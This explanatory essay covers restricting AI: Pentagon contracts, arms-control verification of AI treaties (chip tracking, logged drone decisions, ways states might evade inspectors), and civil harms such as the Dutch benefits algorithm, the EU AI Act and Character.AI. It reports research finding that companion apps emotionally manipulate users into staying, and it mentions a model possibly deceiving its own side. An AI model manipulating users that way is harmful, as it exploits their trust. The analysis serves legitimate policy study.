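Even a contract that the government had willingly signed would have been a poor safeguard. Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic would have learned of it only through a leak or if the customer had disclosed it. The people the limits protected, such as an American whose messages an agency had searched, were not parties to the contract and in most cases could not have sued to enforce it.

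A contract also covers only one company's product. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its published terms cite Directive 3000.09 and rule out using its system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restricts the Pentagon as long as the policy lasts, but if the Pentagon decides that some weapon needs less human control, the contract's limits may change too, without renegotiation.

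Congress could pass a statute setting limits that apply to every supplier, whoever wins a contract. The Congressional Research Service outlined possible issues for legislators in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The statute could also require the Pentagon to keep records for inspectors, including how often officers reject a machine's recommendation. A later Congress could repeal it, but only by a public vote.

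## Can AI be controlled as nuclear and chemical weapons have been?

Leo XIV compared AI to nuclear weapons in May to make the moral argument that it needs "moral discernment and public control". A technology can need both even if nobody knows how to inspect it. Arms control specialists who draw the same comparison usually make the more ambitious claim that rival states could agree on limits to AI, check each other's compliance, and keep this up for decades.

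The moral case for disarming AI is not evidence that AI can be controlled. The Church has long campaigned for nuclear disarmament, yet New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Cusimano Love (2026) links the two ideas more closely than Leo does. A political scientist at the Catholic University of America, she advises the Holy See's mission to the UN and sits on the board of the Arms Control Association, which published her article. On her reading, disarming AI includes rejecting the view that conflict between states is inevitable, so they should arm. She sees "no daylight" between Leo and Francis on nuclear deterrence, since the encyclical calls the belief that security depends on it "widespread yet erroneous". She also reads Leo as calling just war theory outdated because diplomacy and reconciliation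 now work better than war.

Her account fits the text well, but it makes nuclear arms control an awkward precedent for Leo. American and Soviet arms control grew out of deterrence. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that each side could still destroy the other after being attacked, which left neither with a reason to strike first. Someone who rejects deterrence can admire the inspections in such treaties but not the agreement to remain vulnerable to each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention suits Leo better, because its members gave up a whole class of weapons and do not threaten each other with them.

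### Why some bans held

Treaties have controlled some weapons far better than others. The ratings below are rough. AI has two rows because the largest models and autonomous weapons differ on the features that matter most for inspection.

| | Scarce input | Visible sites | Separable from civil use | Military value | Stigma | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Very high | Strong against use | Yes |
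| Chemical weapons | No | Partly | Partly | Limited | Strong | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | Rarely | Hardly | Doubtful | Strong | No |
| Blinding lasers | No | No | By purpose | Low | Strong | No |
| Anti-personnel mines | No | No | Yes | Moderate | Weakening | No routine visits |
| Largest AI models | Yes, for now | Mostly | Hardly | High | Weak | Not yet |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | Weapon yes, software no | High | Growing | No |

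Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while international inspectors watched. The inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in 2023. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none ever has. The system did not stop all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces used sarin again in 2017.

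The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

Negotiators later tried to add inspections and failed, partly because the same equipment can have civilian and military uses. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. He draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the harder it is to tell military from civilian use, the more intrusive inspections have to be. If the technology is also widely used in ordinary industry, inspectors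 will see many secrets unrelated to weapons. Both problems apply to AI, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widely used in industry.

The ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 as a protocol to the CCW, is more encouraging. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. It has no inspectors either, yet *AI and Arms Control*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, judges that the ban has worked "remarkably well". The report considers a ban on all military AI infeasible but says limits on particular uses may be possible, as with lasers.

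However, armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers. China had offered one for sale and the United States had developed several, but neither country depended on them. A soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot them instead. Autonomous drones are much more useful. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that few people would deny Ukraine the AI-equipped drones it uses to defend itself. Blinding lasers were also banned before they were widely used, and the chance to ban autonomous drones that early is disappearing.

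States can leave a weapons ban when they want the weapon again, as five European countries have done with landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the 1997 Ottawa Treaty in December 2025, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Finland followed, and then Poland on 20 February 2026, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) confirms. Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026) reports that Poland will also manufacture mines. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From Dispensable to Necessary?") concludes that Finland changed its mind mainly because the war altered its assessment of Russian strategy and tactics.

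About 160 states remain in the treaty, but mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The five departing states could leave without violating the treaty, because it allows members to withdraw on six months' notice unless they are at war. Because of that exception, Ukraine declared that it was "suspending" the treaty instead, which Landmine Monitor (2025) calls unlawful.

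### Counting chips and finding data centres

Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. The closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that this concentration would let states follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or halt production if they had to.

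Chips that already exist are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can help find those in large data centres, which need unusual cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

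How much this matters depends on what a treaty forbids. Four proposals would ban training any model with more than a set number of calculations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The times below assume chips equivalent to an Nvidia H100, each performing 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

| Chips at a hidden site | What is visible outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
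| 100,000 | A very large plant, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |

A site that looks like a hotel could break the strictest limit in a month but would need a lifetime to break the most lenient one, so high limits are much easier to enforce. They might still be evaded, because Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with as many as 100,000 chips. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer calculations, so a treaty would soon have to lower its limit to keep covering the same danger. Bomb makers have not been able to cut their need for plutonium in the same way.

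The nuclear record gives some reason for confidence in inspections if they cover undeclared sites. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while it secretly worked on a bomb. States then strengthened the system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that weaker systems had significant failures but the strongest widely used ones have had no known major failure. On this basis, it expresses "qualified optimism" about verification for AI that needs a great deal of computing power.

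### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding a data centre does not reveal whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out. Three are technical. Security features built into chips could log the chips' work, devices on the cables could examine the data that chips exchange, and sensors could check whether a site's power use matches the work it declares. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblowing, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage.

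Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but they fail if everyone involved is loyal or afraid. The chip features and devices would be harder to fool in principle, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round them until engineers solve several problems, and much of the equipment does not exist yet. Inspectors could visit data centres today, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, but they could not watch them continuously.

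Enforcing rules on chip exports could provide some practice at verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that trusted servers send a signal to a chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An exporter could use this to check that a chip sold to Germany had not ended up in China, without learning what it was computing.

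Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. Records of how much computing a laboratory uses could also reveal when it runs experiments and how fast its country could mobilise for a military project. A government that fears such spying will share less, its rival will have more doubts about compliance, and domestic opponents of the treaty will use those doubts to demand even more access. Daley would design the monitoring so that the inspected state can check what the inspectors learned, and would test it before governments settle their positions.

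He also argues that science cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but none had calculated that seven inspections would be enough and three too few. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

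### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

Counting chips would not show whether a drone chooses its own targets. A drone can run on a small processor, and the same aircraft can attack under remote control or by itself, depending on its software. Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may be just a setting.

A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. Software has no such physical signature. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that armies would consider an inspection of their code far too intrusive, and that even if they allowed one, they could load a different version onto a drone soon afterwards.

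Copying creates a similar problem for large models. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching workers cut it up, but nobody can prove that they have deleted the last copy of a model, because copies cost almost nothing and fit on a few disks. A developer that had finished a forbidden model could hide a copy even if inspectors later found the data centre. Daley argues that detection after the model has been copied "provides information, not a warning", and so wants monitoring during training.

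A drone's behaviour in battle offers some evidence of whether it is autonomous. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human operator, or for hundreds of drones that adapt together to events. Investigators can also examine wreckage, which is plentiful when armies lose many drones. A drone that had no way to receive commands was probably autonomous, while one without a specialised AI chip probably was not. But many military drones encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a swarm may be following preprogrammed routes.

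A sealed device inside the drone might give better evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting hardware designed for data centres to this purpose. The drone's owner could stop the checks at any moment, but the other side would notice and could do the same.

### Records of who decided

Altmann, a physicist, proposed with Mark Gubrud in 2013 that inspectors check what a weapon did rather than what it could do. They developed the idea with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of researchers. In its working paper, ICRAC (2018) calls it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option. Under their scheme, a treaty would require a named person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, perhaps with an exception for short-range defences such as a ship's gun. Checking would take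 four steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the orders, and the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon keeps its own record of the attack.
2. A program converts each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the record.
3. An international body collects the codes and the time of each attack, while the army keeps the records.
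4. Months later, when the records would no longer help an enemy, the body asks for some of them and checks that they still produce the same codes.

The body could check a random sample of attack records instead of all of them. Suppose an army carried out 1,000 drone attacks in a year and 50 of them were autonomous. If inspectors chose 60 records at random, they would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 50. An army that made only one or two autonomous attacks would probably go undetected, but it would also gain little from them.

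This assumes that the records are genuine and complete. A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the program made the code, but not that the operator's video was real. An army could also leave out an attack. Inspectors would have to compare the list with wreckage, witness accounts and satellite images, and Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study how states might cheat.

An accurate record would show how long the operator looked at the target, so an inspector could find an officer who spent 20 seconds on each name, but it could not prove that the operator understood the decision. Armies could keep the same kind of record for decision-support systems.

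### What AI researchers could contribute

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, want AI researchers to work on these problems. In their June 2026 paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they argue that arms control has reduced earlier dangers but lacks the tools to deal with military AI. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. No comparable test shows in advance that a military AI system will behave dangerously. Research into the inner workings of models may one day provide such a test, but its results are not yet conclusive enough to persuade a rival government.

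Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the nuclear analogy is imperfect. Governments built the bomb, whereas companies lead in AI, and AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suggest that states could begin by sharing information about military AI before agreeing on limits. Researchers could work out which code, data and logs rivals might inspect without learning too much, and test whether limits on computing power would make military AI safer. Such limits might work for large models that help plan a campaign, but are unlikely to work for small drones.

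States could agree to keep today's language models away from decisions to fire, even without understanding how the models work. It therefore goes too far to argue that, because a model might deceive its own side, nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if armies deployed these models.

Their best argument is that each state has reason to want people in charge of its enemy's weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the warning and reported it as a false alarm. Americans benefited from his judgment as much as Russians did.

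Technical work may be necessary for a treaty, but it does not guarantee one. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests used many of them. Doubts about verification were still among the main objections when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and the United States has not ratified it since. Work on verification could also serve as a guide for evaders, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes.

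### Rules that bind only the honest

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons can point to the Soviet biological weapons programme. They argue that if inspectors cannot catch cheats, a ban gives states that break it an advantage over those that obey it.

How much undetected cheating matters depends on what the cheat can gain. Small violations are easy to hide but seldom decide a war. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet programme never gave Moscow a clear military advantage, partly because germs are hard to aim and the Americans had other ways to retaliate. A large force of autonomous drones could be worth much more in battle, but an army would need to train with it and use it on a large scale to get that benefit, and by then its enemy would have wreckage to examine.

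The harder case is a state that obeys the ban until war comes and then updates all its drones overnight. Inspections before the war would find no violation because none would have happened yet. The other side could then update its own drones, and that prospect might discourage both from going first. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that states generally enforce arms control through reciprocity, since no outside authority can force them to comply. For autonomous weapons, relying on reciprocity would come uncomfortably close to the deterrence that Leo rejects.

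A rule can change what armies do even if nobody can verify compliance in advance. The laws of war forbid soldiers to kill prisoners. No inspector can check beforehand that soldiers will obey, but armies train them to follow the rule and sometimes prosecute those who break it. A ban on autonomous weapons could similarly affect what officers learn, what companies agree to build and what governments admit to buying. It would do much less to restrain governments that care about neither their reputation nor their own laws.

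That is a good reason to adopt a rule against machines that choose human targets even before anyone can fully verify compliance. But the withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that it is a much weaker reason for a state to give up a capability it may need to survive. Russia never joined that treaty, so better inspections of its members would not have reassured Finland. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States would have the same weakness, and the states closest to a hostile army would probably be the first to leave.

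## Which uses of AI in civil life should be restricted?

Restricting AI is easier in civil life than in war, provided the government wants to do it. A government needs no treaty with a rival to change how its own tax office treats families. Its courts can order officials to hand over records, and voters can remove the people in charge. Choosing what to restrict is harder, because the uses have so little in common. In May Leo spoke of algorithms that deny people healthcare or work based on prejudiced data, and by September he had added surveillance and manipulation. Parents and teachers also worry about what chatbots do to children.

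### The machine or the institution

One way to judge whether an AI system is responsible for a wrong is to imagine clerks doing its work by hand. If the clerks would wrong people just as badly, the fault lies mainly in the institution's rules, and removing the software would leave those rules in place. If much of the wrong would disappear, the AI is a real part of the cause.

When an institution uses AI to decide who gets a loan, a job or medical care, the usual wrong is injustice, meaning that someone loses what they were due for a reason that should not have counted. This happened long before computers, as when American lenders in the 1930s used maps to refuse mortgages across whole Black neighbourhoods. AI makes such decisions more uniform across institutions. If one prejudiced manager turns away a job applicant, the applicant can try the next firm, but if most firms buy the same screening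 program, they may all reject the applicant because of the same mistake.

Surveillance often wrongs people by dominating them. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes domination as living under someone's power to interfere with you at will, even if they never use it. A woman who knows that the police could identify every face at a protest may stay at home even though nobody has threatened her. AI makes this kind of domination much easier. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needed about 90,000 staff and even more informants to watch 16 million people. Software that recognises faces and searches messages needs far fewer people, so there are fewer who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

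Companion apps, which simulate conversation with an invented friend or partner, can manipulate their users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of 1,200 farewells, the app pressed the user to stay, for instance by making them feel guilty for leaving. A company that does this deceives its customers about why the conversation is continuing. One of the six apps never did this, so the blame belongs mostly to the companies that design for longer sessions.

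People can also lose an ability by depending on AI, even when no one deceives them. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors later worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the AI arrived. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. An adult can choose to accept such a loss in return for better results, but when a child never learns to write an essay, adults have made that choice for someone who does not yet know what the ability is worth.

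### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and later reclaims any overpayment. From April 2013 to July 2020, it used a self-learning algorithm to help decide whose claims to check, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that this "risk classification model" scored each application by how likely it was to be inaccurate. A low income raised a family's score, and nationality was another risk factor. Officials then checked the applications with high scores.

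The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed every application from 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that parents of foreign descent were, on average, up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks or other action.

A check could ruin a family because, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs had no right to any allowance. The highest administrative court supported this rule. A parent with an allowance of €12,000 who could not account for €300 might have to repay all €12,000. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families.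 The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model gave officials a score without reasons, so they could not tell whether a family scored high because of a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport. Many parents could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong. Amnesty found that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model, and that parents who suffered discrimination had no effective remedy (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling*, 2021).

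The algorithm that Amnesty blames for the false accusations chose whom to check, but officials made the accusations, and the rule requiring full repayment made them disastrous. The model was partly responsible for the unfair selection, but the institution was responsible for most of the cruelty. A separate anti-fraud team also stopped payments to hundreds of parents at once because it suspected their childcare agency. In a story in the AI Incident Database, Politico could not establish why the mother it profiled had become a target. If the tax authority had picked families at random and kept the same repayment rule, it would still have ruined many of them, though the harm would have been spread more evenly.

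A self-learning model can make unfair selection worse over time. For example, two groups of 10,000 families might each have errors in 5% of their applications. If officials check 2,000 families in one group and 1,000 in the other, they will find about 100 errors in the first and 50 in the second. A model that learns from these errors without adjusting for the number of checks will rate the first group as twice as risky and send officials back to it. Checking a random sample of applications every year would show that the two groups make errors equally often.

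In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva set out Amnesty's own remedy, a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them to score people as potential suspects of crime or fraud. A proxy is a feature that correlates with another, as postcode often does with ethnicity. The ban on nationality is clear and would have removed one source of discrimination. The ban on proxies is much harder to apply, because income, address and family size all vary with ethnicity to some degree, and a regulator would have to decide how strong a correlation to allow.

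Another ban might also have changed little without enforcement. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that the Dutch privacy watchdog found the tax authority had already broken the law by keeping nationality data on 1.4 million people. According to the article, other EU countries use similar scoring systems, but none has had a comparable official investigation. The Dutch record may look worse than others partly because Dutch authorities investigated.

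A rule covering all decisions about allowances, not only those involving AI, would have prevented most of the harm. Before stopping or reclaiming an allowance, an official should have to tell the family what the error is, show them the evidence and hear their reply, and should then reclaim only the amount in dispute. This protects a family whether a model, a neighbour's complaint or a prejudiced clerk flagged it. It also makes someone responsible for the decision. According to DutchNews.nl (2022), nobody had yet lost their job over the scandal when the government admitted institutional racism in May 2022.

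### Are human decisions any better?

Defenders of such systems reply that officials were biased long before they had software, and that nobody can inspect an official's mind. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. Judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, and were legally required to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from records of arrests between 2008 and 2013.

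The records could not show what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, so the researchers relied on the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that cases reach them more or less by chance. They estimated that the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by about 25% while jailing the same number of people, or cut the number in jail by about 42% without increasing missed dates, while also reducing racial disparities. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%.

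Those were simulations, and judges in a real court may ignore the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override a risk tool. Nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The remaining tenth were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked.

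A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to algorithms. The court gave a judge a risk score in some cases but not others. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and estimated that following the algorithm alone would have made them worse. The score came from a simple points system, so a better model might have done better, but an agency cannot use Kleinberg's results for a strong model to justify buying a weak one.

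The argument that AI is easier to audit than a person is stronger than the argument about accuracy. An inspector can give a model the same application twice, changing only the nationality, and see whether the score differs. This test doesn't work on an official, who will remember the first application. The Dutch human rights institute could measure discrimination because the tax authority had records of every application, but parents had waited years for anyone to investigate. A model is easier to audit than a person only if its owner must let outsiders audit it.

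### What the EU forbids and what it allows

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the most developed attempt to turn these concerns into law. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, describes it as essentially a product safety law that sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans a few uses, puts conditions on a larger group and leaves most of the rest alone.

Article 5 of the Act contains the forbidden uses. The original eight, which have applied since February 2025, are:

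- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, with the same result
- scoring people on their behaviour or character so that they suffer in unrelated or disproportionate ways
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile alone
- building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
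- inferring emotions at work or in education
- inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as a face
- identifying people in public places in real time for the police.

*High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight areas in the high-risk class, including education, employment, public benefits and law enforcement. Companies may sell systems in this class, but they must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and enable human supervision.

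A call centre, for example, may not use software to infer from workers' voices whether they are bored or angry, except for medical or safety reasons. It may use software to rank job applicants if the system meets the duties for high-risk systems. A bad ranking may harm someone more than a bad guess about their mood. But an employer has to choose among applicants somehow, and software may help it choose more fairly, while it doesn't need to monitor workers' feelings to run a call centre.

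The Act would put the Dutch model in the high-risk class. It covers systems that assess eligibility for benefits, and a system in one of the listed areas always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, as the copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya confirms. A lawyer might even argue that the model broke the ban on disproportionate scoring. The high-risk duties alone would have dealt with some of its faults but not the worst one:

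| Fault in the Dutch case | Closest duty in the AI Act | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody assessed the effect on rights | Public bodies must do so before using the system | Probably, if someone outside the tax authority read the assessment |
| Officials saw scores without reasons | Providers must make outputs clear enough for a person to supervise | Yes, if officials had time for each file |
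| Parents could not learn why they had become targets | People can ask what part a system played in a decision | Partly, since choosing whom to check may not count as a decision |
| A small error cost the whole allowance | None | No |

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a fair reason, because a company cannot easily prove it meets a standard that does not exist. But the delay does little harm to the regulators who caused it, while people who apply for jobs and benefits must rely only on older laws on discrimination and data protection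 for another 16 months.

The high-risk duties will not apply to a design already on the market before the deadline unless its maker changes it significantly. But the Act as first passed required systems that public authorities use to comply by August 2030.

The amendment also allows more organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. This is sensible, since nobody can measure discrimination against a group without knowing who belongs to it. It is also compatible with Amnesty's proposal to keep such data out of the scoring. But the new article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, so a tax office can choose not to check.

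### Exceptions for police and national security

The ban on live facial recognition has three exceptions. If national law allows it, police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded video, such as footage of the previous day's protest, for which police must follow the high-risk rules instead.

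National security is a much wider exception, because the Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog points out that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. Software that tracks a radical protest group, for example, could be called a police tool or a security tool, and a government that chooses the second label escapes every duty in the Act. EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), a guest article on the site of a European digital rights network, warns that the exception could allow mass surveillance of protests and discriminatory treatment of migrants. In Computer Weekly, Caterina Rodelli of the campaign group Access Now makes a similar complaint about lie detectors and face recognition at borders.

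The EU has a legal reason for the exception, since its treaties leave national security to member states, so it did not need to find these uses harmless. But the law is weakest for the institutions with the most power over people's liberty, including those that keep the suspect lists and border databases Leo described in October. National parliaments could close much of this gap without waiting for the EU to act.

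### The ban on nudification apps

The newest ban in the EU's AI Act, on nudification apps, took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). These apps turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude image of the same person. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the ban followed worldwide anger over images that people had made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Michael McNamara, one of the two members of the European Parliament who steered the law, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the purpose of the apps is to humiliate and degrade real people, overwhelmingly women.

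The ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person made without their explicit consent. A company may not offer a system intended to produce such material. It also may not offer a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it. The second rule matters more for a product like Grok, which is not sold as a nudification app. Cartoons, medical images and pictures made with consent remain legal. The amendment's preamble adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images, which makes the ban a particularly clear example of restricting use.

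Companies that break the EU's ban on AI nudification face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). That should worry a large company with offices in Europe, but it may not worry an anonymous website elsewhere. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but regulators will probably need help from search engines, payment companies and app stores.

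The AI Act's duties on users do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A boy who makes a nude image of a classmate therefore does not break the Act, and his conduct is a matter for criminal law. The ban can still protect the classmate by making the app harder for him to find.

### Limits on AI in schools

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

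The evidence behind such decisions is thin. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey shows how much a chatbot's design can affect learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and others a tutoring chatbot built to give hints and withhold answers. A third group practised without AI. Compared with that group, practice marks were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. In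 a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the third group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

The students had therefore performed better without learning more, and some had learned less. The models were older than today's, but a more capable chatbot would make it even easier to skip the work. These results favour regulating how students use AI over banning it. A school policy that allowed an AI tutor for practice but banned chatbots for essays would fit the evidence better than either district's policy.

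The bans are easier to defend as a temporary measure. A ten-year-old loses little by waiting two years for an AI tutor whose benefits are doubtful, and a district can lift a ban more easily than it can teach a whole year group what it missed. But if the moratorium covers every classroom, the district will have no comparison group and will learn little from the wait. Los Angeles could pick some schools by lottery to use a well-designed tutor, then test all students without AI at the end of the year. Neither district can do much about chatbots at home, where students may do most of their copying.

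### Character.AI

A school can control what happens in its classrooms, but children use companion apps in private. Character.AI let users, many of them teenagers, talk for hours with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months in intense conversations with one of its characters. Other families also sued. The company stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company, agreed to settle several of the cases.

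Futurism reported that Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would continue and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

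No court has found that the chatbot caused a death. A settlement does not establish the facts, and a few cases cannot show how often such harm occurs. Depression may lead a teenager to use a chatbot, so even a strong link between heavy use and distress would not show that the chatbot caused the distress. The best studies involve adults. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But the participants had chosen how much to use it. In separate experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person did.

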